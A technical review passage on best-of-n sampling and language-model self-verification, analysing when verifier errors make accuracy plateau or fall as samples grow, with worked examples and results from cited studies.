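The three accuracies are identical up to n = 2, but their limits are 48 points apart. AUROC therefore predicts the benefit of a second sample well, but both AUROC and the start of an accuracy curve are poor guides to accuracy at large n.

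The limit also depends on how often the verifier makes very large errors. Suppose its score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a random error. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the evidence that an answer is correct keeps getting stronger as its score rises, and accuracy approaches 100% as more samples are drawn. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and so produces very large errors more often, the evidence stops getting stronger beyond a certain score and accuracy levels off. For p = 0.3 and an AUROC of 0.8, it levels off at 65%. With even heavier tails, accuracy can eventually fall.

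Even when the limit is 100%, accuracy may approach it slowly. Yano and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed scores, the remaining error shrinks roughly like a power of n, whereas with perfect selection it would shrink exponentially.

The top of the score distribution is also hard to estimate because few answers fall there. Iyengar used six attempts per SWE-Bench issue to forecast the accuracy of choosing the top-scoring patch. When he assumed normal tails instead of using the observed ones, his forecast for 16 attempts was 7 points too low. Even with the observed tails, his average error was 3.3 points, twice that of a simple power law fitted to the accuracy curve.

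### Why a concave curve rules out a decline

The graded verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The slopes are 3.3, 2.3, 0.7 and 0. The slope at a given score determines the odds that an answer with that score is correct, so on a concave curve a higher-scoring answer is at least as likely to be correct as a lower-scoring one. Drawing another sample can't lower the winning score, so it can't lower the expected accuracy.

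Dorner and colleagues prove this from the integral. Gui and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that if the share of correct answers never falls as the score rank rises, neither does best-of-n accuracy. On a single question, then, accuracy can decline only if the curve is not concave. The curve of a yes/no verifier with t above f is a steeper line followed by a flatter one, which is always concave, so accuracy with such a verifier can level off but not fall.

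### Stopping at a threshold instead

Rejection sampling can also use graded scores, by stopping at the first answer that reaches a chosen threshold. Its accuracy is again P and it takes 1/s draws on average, with P and s now measured at that threshold.

Raising the threshold moves the operating point left along the ROC curve, so fewer answers pass and the search takes longer. As F approaches zero, the ratio of T to F approaches T′(0), the slope of the curve at the origin. The accuracy of rejection sampling therefore approaches the same limit as that of best-of-n. With enough draws, both methods return answers from the very top of the score range.

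Before that limit, rejection sampling uses its draws more efficiently than best-of-n. With the strict verifier, it needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, draws on average and is always right. Best-of-6 is right only 74% of the time, because the verifier rejects all six answers in three cases out of ten. Rejection sampling keeps drawing until the verifier accepts an answer, while best-of-n always draws n answers.

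Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling that draws n answers on average is always at least as accurate as best-of-n. However, with rejection sampling the user can control the number of draws only indirectly, through the threshold, and it is difficult to draw the answers in parallel.

The name "rejection sampling" can also mislead. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure "accept-if-correct" and reserves "rejection sampling" for methods that accept each draw with a calculated probability. The paper's own version sometimes accepts an answer that the verifier rejects, to stay closer to the generator's usual output.

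The limit may also matter for training. Reinforcement learning can use the verifier's acceptance as the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dorner and colleagues show that as the penalty goes to zero, the best possible policy gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling with that verifier. A model trained perfectly this way would therefore be no more accurate than rejection sampling from the original model.

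### Ties at the top grade

When a verifier uses only a few distinct grades, the limit is easy to read off. Let R_b be the share of answers with grade b or lower, R_{b−1} the share with a grade below b, and P_b the share of answers with grade b that are correct. Iyengar proves that if ties are broken at random,

$$A_n = \sum_b \left(R_b^{\,n} - R_{b-1}^{\,n}\right)P_b$$

The bracketed term is the probability that b is the highest grade among the n answers. As n grows, the highest grade that the verifier ever gives on the question becomes almost certain to appear, and accuracy approaches the precision of that grade. This grade may be below the top of the scale.

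This agrees with the slope formula, because answers that share the top grade form the first straight segment of the ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues show that drawing the curve with straight segments gives the correct best-of-n accuracy for tied scores.

If a model gives too many of its own answers the top grade, accuracy levels off early and at a low value. In one case, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 programs the top grade of 10, although only 4 of the 16 were correct. If further samples followed the same proportions, best-of-n would be right at most a third of the time, compared with 25% for a single sample. Almost all of that gain would come from the first few samples, because the chance that none of four programs gets a 10 is only 0.4%.

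Splitting a crowded top grade can raise the limit a lot while barely changing AUROC. In the worked example, 10 correct and 7 wrong answers get the top grade of 10. Suppose a finer scale gave 6 of those correct answers and 1 of the wrong ones an 11. The limit would rise from 59% to 86%, but AUROC would rise only from 0.800 to 0.808, and the gain from a second sample would grow only from 12.6 to 12.9 points. Reaching the new limit would take more samples because only 7% of answers would get an 11. About 32 samples would give a 90% chance of including at least one.

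Gondara and colleagues found that, with separate language-model judges, the number of ties depended on the grading format rather than the judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that going from 9 grades to 99 greatly reduced ties for most ways of turning a judge's probabilities into a whole-number grade, but not for taking the single most likely grade. Even when two whole-number grades tied, the judge's average grade could often identify the better response. These comparisons were between pairs of responses, so they don't show how much best-of-n would gain at large n.

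### Tests on mathematics problems

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas on GSM8K and MATH500 with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. The verifier reasoned about each answer and gave it a score from 0 to 10. In some experiments they averaged five scores per answer to get finer distinctions.

They drew and scored 1,000 answers to each of a small set of GSM8K questions. From these answers, they estimated the ROC curve and used it to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close to the accuracy measured by repeatedly resampling from the same answers. This is weak evidence about new samples, because the curve and the measured accuracy came from the same data, but it shows that the formulas work with coarse, tied scores.

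On one question answered by Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same for every verifier up to n = 3 and then diverged. The verifiers' ROC curves were similar in the top right corner but had different slopes at the origin, as the theory requires.

On another question, Llama-3.2-3B scored its own answers, which tests self-verification directly. Its ROC curve was not fully concave, so the proof that rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-n did not apply. Rejection sampling was still more accurate than best-of-n at the same average number of draws, and it also did better when a larger model, Llama-4-17B-16E, was the verifier. The prediction errors stayed below one percentage point. The same pattern held on a second question, which Llama-3.2-3B solved only 6.7% of the time.

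Rejection sampling often stopped after a few draws even when the threshold was the maximum score. Top scores were evidently common, and accuracy levels off early when many answers receive the top score.

The larger test covered the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers and two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, verified them, so this was not a test of self-verification. Rejection sampling was limited to 25 draws per question, and running out counted as a wrong answer. It still beat best-of-n at equal average compute on both benchmarks, though best-of-n caught up as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples, and a clear gap appeared only with more. The theory covers one question at a time, but these results suggest its main predictions also hold for averages over a benchmark.

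Early plateaus are common across a broader set of curves. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) analysed 185 pools of scored answers in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, using a method that works for reward models, unit-test counts and a model's own token probabilities. The median accuracy curve was within about 3 points of its best value by n = 10.

Accuracy varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On MATH500, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model as the verifier, the accuracy curves of single questions ranged from 0 to 100% while the benchmark average rose smoothly. Rare answers can also have a large effect on accuracy at large n. Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that if about one draw in 700 produces an answer that outscores all the others, such answers can change best-of-64 accuracy by more than six points. A pool of a few dozen answers per question would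 usually contain none of them.

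## How accuracy can fall as samples are added

The first well-known decline appears in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to write solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model of the same size on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. When they returned the solution with the highest estimate for each test problem, accuracy rose up to 400 samples and then began to fall.

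The verifier was a separate network that had learned from the answer key, so this was not self-verification. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large enough search finds "adversarial" solutions, which are wrong but score highly with the verifier. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and took this as a hint that the verifier relies on fairly coarse heuristics. Such heuristics could fail on unusual solutions even if they work on typical ones. But the curve is an average over many problems, and more than one mechanism could produce its shape.

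On a single question, accuracy can fall as samples are added only if higher-scoring answers are sometimes less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones (the ROC curve is then not concave). With graded scores, this can happen when a few wrong answers outscore all the correct ones. It can happen even with yes/no verdicts, because on some questions the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

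### Wrong answers with the highest scores

Best-of-n selects a correct answer when the highest-scoring correct sample outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Both scores rise as n grows, and long-run accuracy depends on which rises faster. Yano and colleagues call this "tail competition" because only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter once n is large.

The normal distribution shows how this works. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

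$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

With few samples, the means matter most. But the second term keeps growing, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins, however small the difference. Whether a second sample helps depends on the means, and the limit depends on the spreads, which gives four patterns:

| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
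| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0 |

If the spreads are equal, the selected answer almost always comes from the group with the higher mean when n is large enough. The third pattern resembles the 2021 curve. A verifier can be right on average and help when n is small, yet return almost only wrong answers when n is very large.

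To estimate where the advantage changes hands, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal:

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Solving for n gives the turnover scale

$$n^* = e^{r^2/2}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong answers is 0.3 larger, n* is about 260. If the standard deviation is instead 0.5 larger, n* falls to about 7, and if it is only 0.2 larger, n* rises to about 270,000.

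The turnover scale is not the best number of samples. It marks roughly where the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one, and by then accuracy may have been falling for some time. Take p = 0.3, correct scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, so that n* is again about 260:

| n | Coverage | Best-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|
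| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 40% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 100 | 100% | 48% |
| 260 | 100% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37% |

Accuracy peaks near n = 20, less than a tenth of n*. Yano and colleagues found that n* agreed well with the best n in simulations with normally distributed scores, but the table shows that it can be far off. They describe n* as a leading-order estimate, not an exact optimum.

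Accuracy peaks early in this example because the highest-scoring answers are not the most reliable. Answers that score about 2.4 are correct 53% of the time, the highest rate for any score. Above 2.4, accuracy falls as the score rises, and answers that score 5 are correct only 23% of the time, compared with 30% for an answer chosen at random. The winning score is usually near 2.4 with 20 samples and well above it with 1,000.

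### Tests on real reward-model scores

Yano and colleagues tested the account on samples Brown and colleagues released, which include 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and generating model. Six trained reward models scored the answers, so this too is evidence about separate verifiers.

The conditions for an eventual decline were common. The paper summarises scores from six reward models for three combinations of benchmark and generator. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, accuracy should rise and then fall in 71% of cases, rise throughout in about 18%, fall throughout in 10%, and dip and then recover in 1%.

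These percentages assume normal distributions, but real scores are often not normally distributed. For one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, 45% of the sets of scores for correct answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality, compared with only 23% of the sets for wrong answers. Most of the summarised distributions also had a shorter tail at the top than at the bottom, so a rule based on the overall variance may misjudge the top scores.

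Even where the pattern holds, the turning point n* can be more samples than anyone would realistically draw. Putting the reported means and variances for the same reward model into the formula gives an n* of a few hundred for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and under 100 on MATH. For the much weaker generator Pythia-12B on MATH, the two spreads are nearly equal and n* is far too large to reach in practice.

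The measured curves are less dramatic than 71% might suggest. For the four reward models with tabulated results, accuracy over all problems rose with every doubling of n from 32 to 8,192. It fell only in a subset of cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, their term for curves in which wrong answers win at large n:

| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking subset, n = 32 | Hacking subset, n = 8,192 |
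|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

In the subset, accuracy with the three Skywork models peaked at 256 or 512 samples, and with the fourth model it was already falling at 32. The size of the final drop is somewhat doubtful. With 8,192 samples drawn from a pool of 10,000, the result for each problem depends largely on the few highest-scoring answers in that pool. If problems were selected for the subset because their top answers were wrong, that selection would account for part of a steep fall at the end. The finding that average accuracy keeps rising is more reliable, and it means that overall accuracy on a benchmark can rise even when extra samples do harm on many of its problems.

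### Questions on which acceptance is a bad sign

A yes/no verifier's scores have no upper tail, but average accuracy on a benchmark can still rise and then fall. As samples are added, accuracy on each question moves from p to the verifier's precision P, which is higher than p when t exceeds f and lower when f exceeds t. A benchmark with both kinds of question therefore averages rising and falling curves.

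Suppose half the questions are easy: each sampled answer is correct with probability p = 0.6, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The other half are hard, with p = 0.2, and the verifier accepts 2% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones. The few answers it accepts on the hard questions are therefore mostly wrong.

| n | Easy half | Hard half | Average accuracy | Average coverage |
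|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Average accuracy peaks near n = 5 because accuracy rises quickly on the easy half of the questions and falls slowly on the hard half. On an easy question, the verifier accepts 66% of all answers, so a handful of samples almost always includes an accepted one, and further samples add little. On a hard question, it accepts about 5%. With few samples, it usually rejects them all and the selector picks one at random, which is correct about 20% of the time. With more samples, the verifier is more likely to accept at least one, but an accepted answer is correct only 8% of the time, so accuracy falls. In any mixture of this kind, changes in average accuracy at large n come from the questions with the lowest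 acceptance rates, because accuracy on the others has already leveled off.

Whether accuracy falls therefore depends on what the selector does when the verifier rejects every sample. For the abstaining selector that Iyengar analyses, accuracy on a question never falls as n grows. In the example, it starts at 0.27 and rises to the same limit of 0.45. If two experimenters had the same answers and verdicts but used selectors that handle total rejection differently, one could report a decline and the other a steady rise.

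#### Why the pooled ROC curve looks fine

The problem does not show in statistics pooled across both halves. Three quarters of the correct answers come from easy questions, where the verifier accepts most correct answers, and two thirds of the wrong answers come from hard questions, where it accepts almost nothing. The pooled rates are therefore t = 0.68 and f = 0.14, with an AUROC of 0.77 and a concave ROC curve. With these rates and the average p of 0.4, the accept-or-reject formula gives a steady rise in accuracy to 76%, but the true limit is 45%.

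As in Iyengar's SWE-Bench data, the verifier looks better on the pooled curve because it can tell easy questions from hard ones. Measuring each question separately avoids this problem but needs a lot of data. In the example, a hundred labelled answers to a hard question would include about 20 correct ones, of which the verifier would most likely accept none or one. It would accept about five of the 80 wrong ones. These counts would be too small to show that f exceeds t.

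#### The same effect in majority voting

Majority voting gives the clearest evidence that mixing questions can make an accuracy curve fall. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that if a model's most common answer to a question is wrong but it sometimes finds the right one, then as samples are added, coverage on that question tends to 100% but voting accuracy tends to zero, because the wrong answer becomes more certain to win the vote.

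Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that average accuracy under majority voting can rise and then fall as votes are added. If a model answers questions with two possible answers, and is right 85% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half, average accuracy is 62.5% with one vote and 64.6% with three, and then declines towards 50%. It rises at first because accuracy improves quickly on the easy half and falls slowly on the hard half, where the vote is close. They measured the same rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions from the MMLU benchmark. When they split the questions by difficulty, accuracy rose on the easy ones and fell on the hard ones.

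Accuracy can fall on some questions without lowering the average. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each MATH-500 problem. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at about 45% by n = 64.

A wrong answer can be the most common one without receiving the verifier's highest score. Best-of-n selection agrees with voting only to the extent that the verifier's scores correlate with how often the model gives each answer.

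### What theory allows when rewards are imperfect

Both mechanisms apply to particular score distributions. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked more generally how badly best-of-n can do if only a reward model's average error is known. They measure that error as ε², the mean squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward over typical samples.

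For questions with right and wrong answers, their result says that the error rate of best-of-n is at most a constant times

$$e^{-np} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term reflects the chance that no sample is correct, and it shrinks quickly. The second grows with n because best-of-n can make any given answer up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the reward model's mistakes are concentrated in rare answers, selection can therefore multiply the average squared error by up to n.

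For example, suppose that p = 0.3 and that a reward model ranks every answer correctly except for one kind of wrong answer, which makes up one sample in a thousand and scores higher than everything else. The reward model's AUROC is 0.999. Best-of-n accuracy peaks at 98% near n = 16, then falls to 90% at n = 100 and 37% at n = 1,000, when the samples usually include the overrated answer.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. For any n, there is some problem and some reward model with average error ε for which the loss is about that large, up to logarithmic factors. But an imperfect verifier doesn't always cause a decline. A yes/no verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, on a question with p = 0.2, has a mean squared error of 0.1. The bound exceeds 1 at n = 10, so it no longer limits the loss, while actual accuracy rises to 69% and stays there. Average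 error alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a verifier's mistakes will make accuracy level off or fall.

In experiments, the outcome varied with the reward model. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer questions from three benchmarks and applied best-of-8,192 with four separately trained reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample:

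| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only the fall on GSM8K is clearly larger than the margin of error. With OASST as the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as n grew, while the score of the selected answer kept rising. With the other three reward models, accuracy at n = 8,192 was still higher than with a single sample, though it could have peaked at a smaller n and then fallen a long way.

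#### Is best-of-n itself at fault?

Huang and colleagues show that, for tasks where quality is a matter of degree, the loss from best-of-n can be of order ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n, whereas a more cautious selection rule has a loss of order ε. For ε = 0.01, these losses are roughly 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to how this result measures both error and success. Multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the squared error but not which answer wins. They therefore measure error by how often the reward model and the true reward rank two typical samples differently. They measure success by the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the same model, with ties counted as half. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n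 is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other rule that only draws and scores samples could do much better in the worst case.

The disagreement matters little for questions with right and wrong answers. Each percentage point of accuracy on these questions adds exactly half a point to the win rate, so the two measures are equivalent. Both papers also find that best-of-n is close to optimal in this setting if n is well chosen. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, a suitable n is, up to a constant factor, (1/p) ln(1/ε), or about 30 samples for p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

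The two papers agree about large n. Sriraman and Block prove a bound for best-of-n with a term proportional to n times the disagreement rate, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to lose quality once n is too large. Each paper proposes a selection rule whose guarantee does not worsen with n. The right n is hard to choose in practice because it depends on p and on the reward model's error, which are usually unknown for a new question.

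### Evidence from models that judge their own answers

There is very little direct evidence that accuracy declines when a model verifies its own samples. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published curve that shows accuracy falling as n grows when a model scores more than 100 of its own answers and returns the top-scoring one. The clear declines at large n all occurred with separately trained verifiers.

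Cost is one likely reason. Zhao and colleagues stopped their self-verified runs at 200 answers per question, while a reward model can score 10,000 answers for a small fraction of the cost.

Coarse grades may also make the first mechanism rarer. When many answers tie at 10 out of 10, no single wrong answer can outscore the rest, and accuracy falls only if answers graded 10 are less likely to be correct than answers with some lower grade. This can happen, but the model must misgrade answers to the question systematically, not just overrate one of them. Averaging many verdicts per answer makes it easier for a rare overrated answer to win.

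Accuracy on a single question can decline only if the verifier's ROC curve is not fully concave. Dorner and colleagues measured such a curve for Llama-3.2-3B verifying its own answers, which is some indirect evidence that this condition occurs. However, a small dent in an estimated curve can also be noise, and a dent away from the origin does not necessarily lower accuracy at large n.

The closest result to a decline under self-verification comes from Chen, Davis and colleagues. Besides plain voting, they tested a procedure in which GPT-3.5 filtered out the answers it judged wrong before a majority vote among the rest. They report that accuracy under both procedures can rise and then fall as samples are added, although on the physics questions the filtered version's accuracy fell first and then recovered. Because the procedure chose the most common accepted answer rather than the highest-scoring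 one, the decline could be due as much to the vote as to the model's judgment.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) examined questions on which an untrained language-model verifier and a majority vote chose different answers. When exactly one of them was right, the verifier was right in 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of cases on GSM8K for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively, and in 9.5%, 3.6% and 33.3% on MATH-500. So a verifier does sometimes choose a wrong answer over a common correct one. This doesn't show that f exceeds t, because common answers are usually right, and even a somewhat informative verifier will usually be wrong when it disagrees with them. The samples are also small, with only eight disagreements for the largest model on GSM8K.

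Results are mixed when separate language models judge the samples and n is modest. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct picked the best of several answers to open-ended questions, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the choice. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 points at n = 40, with no sign of a peak. GPT-OSS-20B belongs to the same model family as the grader, so part of the gain may come from biases the two models share.

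*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested selection at n = 16 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Language-model judges chose among programs without access to a correct solution, and unit tests determined which programs were correct. Selection could push the judges' scores above what the tests supported, depending on whether the prompt called for strict or lenient judging. Such inflation is a warning sign, but it does not show that accuracy fell. If a judge's average score rises by 20 points while accuracy rises by 5, the score overstates the improvement, but the extra samples have still helped.

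## How a larger pool of answers can make checking easier

Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence against a decline under self-verification. When Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own answers, accuracy was still rising at 200 samples per question. They also argue that a larger pool makes verification more accurate, although it contains more wrong answers that the model could select by mistake.

### From 200 answers to one

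The procedure is the same one that solved the AIME problem about triples. The model generates 200 answers and runs up to 50 separate checks on each, and an answer's score is the share of its checks that return "correct." A high temperature makes the answers vary more.

On every benchmark except AIME, Zhao and colleagues first checked each solution ten times and discarded those that scored below 0.2. When more than 15 solutions shared a final answer, they kept only the 15 with the best preliminary scores. They then ran all 50 checks on the remaining solutions.

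The solution with the highest score becomes the answer, unless the top three solutions have nearly equal scores and disagree on the final answer. In that case, the pairwise tie-break selects the solution that wins the most comparisons.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions.

| | AIME | MATH | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning |
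|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 | 500 | 200 | 140 |
| One sample | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-verification, no tie-break | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Self-verification with tie-break | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| Coverage at 200 | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

The full procedure beat majority voting on all four benchmarks, and more votes would not have closed the gap. With 1,000 samples, majority voting got 3, 460, 120 and 73 questions right on the four benchmarks, respectively.

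Each of these scores comes from a single run, because of the cost. The AIME result, which doubles the score of voting, is the least certain. Even if self-verification correctly answered every question that voting did and four more, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. On MATH the lead is 7 questions out of 500. The 22-question lead on LiveBench Reasoning is much harder to attribute to chance.

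The gains also depended on the type of question. On LiveBench's competition problems, self-verification got 59 of 71 right, compared with 47 for voting. On its Olympiad questions, self-verification got 10 of 44 right, compared with 11 for voting. Those questions ask the model to fill the gaps in a proof from a numbered list of formulas, so the final answer is a string of numbers, which the checking prompt cannot turn into a meaningful theorem. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gained less from checking its own answers. Its self-verification beat voting by 12 questions on LiveBench Math but only tied on LiveBench Reasoning.

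### Implicit scaling

Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the rise to what they call *implicit scaling*. Extra samples give the verifier more wrong answers to reject, but they also include more correct solutions, which vary in quality. One may skip a step that needed justification, leading the verifier to judge it wrong in several checks, while another sets out every step. Best-of-n succeeds if any correct solution outscores all the wrong ones, so having several correct solutions helps.

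To separate this effect from rising coverage, they looked only at "ambiguous" questions, those where at least one of the n answers is correct. Accuracy on these questions rose as n grew, whereas it should have fallen if extra samples only made the verifier's task harder. These runs used 50 checks per solution and no tie-breaks, and the curves average 20 random subsamples of the same 200 answers.

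For a single question, accuracy under this restriction is best-of-n accuracy divided by coverage. At n = 1 it is 100% for any verifier, because the only answer in a qualifying sample is correct, so with an imperfect verifier it must fall at first. Whether it later rises depends on the verifier, as two yes/no verifiers from the discussion of ROC curves show. On a question with p = 0.3, the strict one accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the lenient one accepts every correct answer and 40% of wrong ones.

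| n | Coverage | Strict verifier, given a correct answer | Lenient verifier, given a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 76% | 81% | 66% |
| 8 | 94% | 88% | 55% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 97% | 52% |

A larger pool is more likely to include a correct answer that the strict verifier accepts, even though neither verifier gets better at judging any particular answer. Implicit scaling can therefore happen with fixed error rates, but only if the best correct answers outscore the best wrong ones.

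In the AIME problem about triples, by contrast, the entire rise in best-of-n accuracy comes from coverage. Only one solution was correct, so a larger pool could not add a better-written version of it. The model gave that solution a score of 0.98 and the 124 solutions with the most common wrong answer at most 0.36. It would have picked the correct solution from any sample that included it, so restricted accuracy is 100% at every n.

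### Does the restriction support the conclusion?

The restriction removes samples with no correct answer, but it doesn't hold the number of correct answers fixed. On a question with p = 0.1, qualifying samples contain about 1.5 correct answers on average at n = 10 and 20 at n = 200. Yano and colleagues separate the two effects more finely by writing best-of-n accuracy as a sum over the possible numbers of correct answers. Each term is the probability of that number times the chance of selecting a correct answer from that mix. Restricting to ambiguous questions removes only the term for zero correct answers.

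It is also unclear which questions the curves cover. The text redefines the set at each n, but the figure captions could also describe a fixed set of questions with a correct answer somewhere in the pool of 200. With a fixed set, the curves would again reflect rising coverage, the growing share of questions with at least one correct answer among the n samples.

To reduce noise, Zhao and colleagues also left out every question that a majority vote of 200 answers got right, and every question where 50 random answers would very probably be all correct or all wrong. This leaves few questions. Subtracting the questions that voting solved from those with at least one correct answer gives at most 7 for AIME, 35 for MATH, 46 for LiveBench Math and 62 for LiveBench Reasoning, and the second rule may remove more.

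The second rule also affects the trend because it tends to remove the questions on which extra wrong answers should do the most harm. When correct answers are very rare, a question becomes ambiguous only at large n, and by then a single correct answer is usually mixed with a hundred or more wrong ones. If the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, 50 random answers are all wrong 95% of the time, so the filter probably drops the question.

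On the other hand, the filter makes the late part of the curves more informative. If p is 5%, coverage is already above 99% at n = 100, so nearly every pool of that size or larger passes the filter. A rise between 100 and 200 samples must therefore come from correct answers being selected more often, since coverage and the set of questions barely change.

The evidence therefore supports implicit scaling up to 200 samples on questions that the model occasionally solves but that voting gets wrong. It provides little information about questions the model almost never solves. It also doesn't establish that better writing is the cause, because nobody rated how clear the solutions were, and any other source of variation in the scores of correct answers could produce the same curve.

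*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a study of a separately trained verifier, shows a way to filter prompts without discarding so much. It kept only prompts with both right and wrong answers among 32 samples, then reported results separately for prompts where right answers were a minority. But it made this comparison at only one sample size, so it doesn't test implicit scaling.

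A more direct test would keep one correct answer and add wrong ones. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one correct solution and 0 to 12 wrong ones, but the model then wrote a new answer instead of choosing one. In a related experiment, seeing five sampled solutions always raised the model's average accuracy above its unaided level.

### Comparing solutions and rewriting them

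Zhao and colleagues identify two further aids to self-verification, the first of which is comparing solutions. Language models often overlook a mistake in a solution but do better when told where to look, and the point where two solutions diverge is a good place to look. The tie-break prompts therefore have the model read both solutions line by line, list the disagreements, trace each one to its source, and argue both sides before deciding.

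Tie-breaks added 10 correct answers on MATH, 10 on LiveBench Math, 3 on LiveBench Reasoning and 1 on AIME. Without them, self-verification on MATH was slightly worse than voting. The three best solutions to a MATH question averaged a score of nearly 90%, so the separate checks often gave little reason to prefer one.

The second aid is to rewrite each solution as lemmas and proofs, because step-by-step reasoning helps a model find an answer but can be hard to check. The verifier is told to assume the solution is correct while rewriting it. It then lists suspicious claims and tries to prove each one. A mistake counts as fatal only if correcting it would change the final answer or invalidate the whole approach.

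The evidence for rewriting is thinner. Zhao and colleagues compared the full prompt with other versions on the same 1,080 MATH answers as before, and on 120 answers to 6 AIME questions, with 20 checks per answer:

| Prompt | MATH: correct accepted | MATH: wrong accepted | AIME: correct accepted | AIME: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 86% | 17% | 93% | 7% |
| No rewriting | 84% | 18% | 89% | 12% |
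| Parts checked in separate conversations | 81% | 23% | 89% | 14% |

On MATH, rewriting made a difference of only one or two points. The AIME difference is based on six questions, but it would matter if it held up, because on a question with p = 0.1, precision would be 60% with rewriting and 45% without.

### Weak verification without help

Models did much worse when they were simply asked to check a solution. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark from hard cases left over from their experiments, each pairing a question with a correct and a wrong response from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Other models judged the responses, so this is not self-verification. Because the cases were deliberately chosen to be hard, the error rates are also higher than they would be on typical answers.

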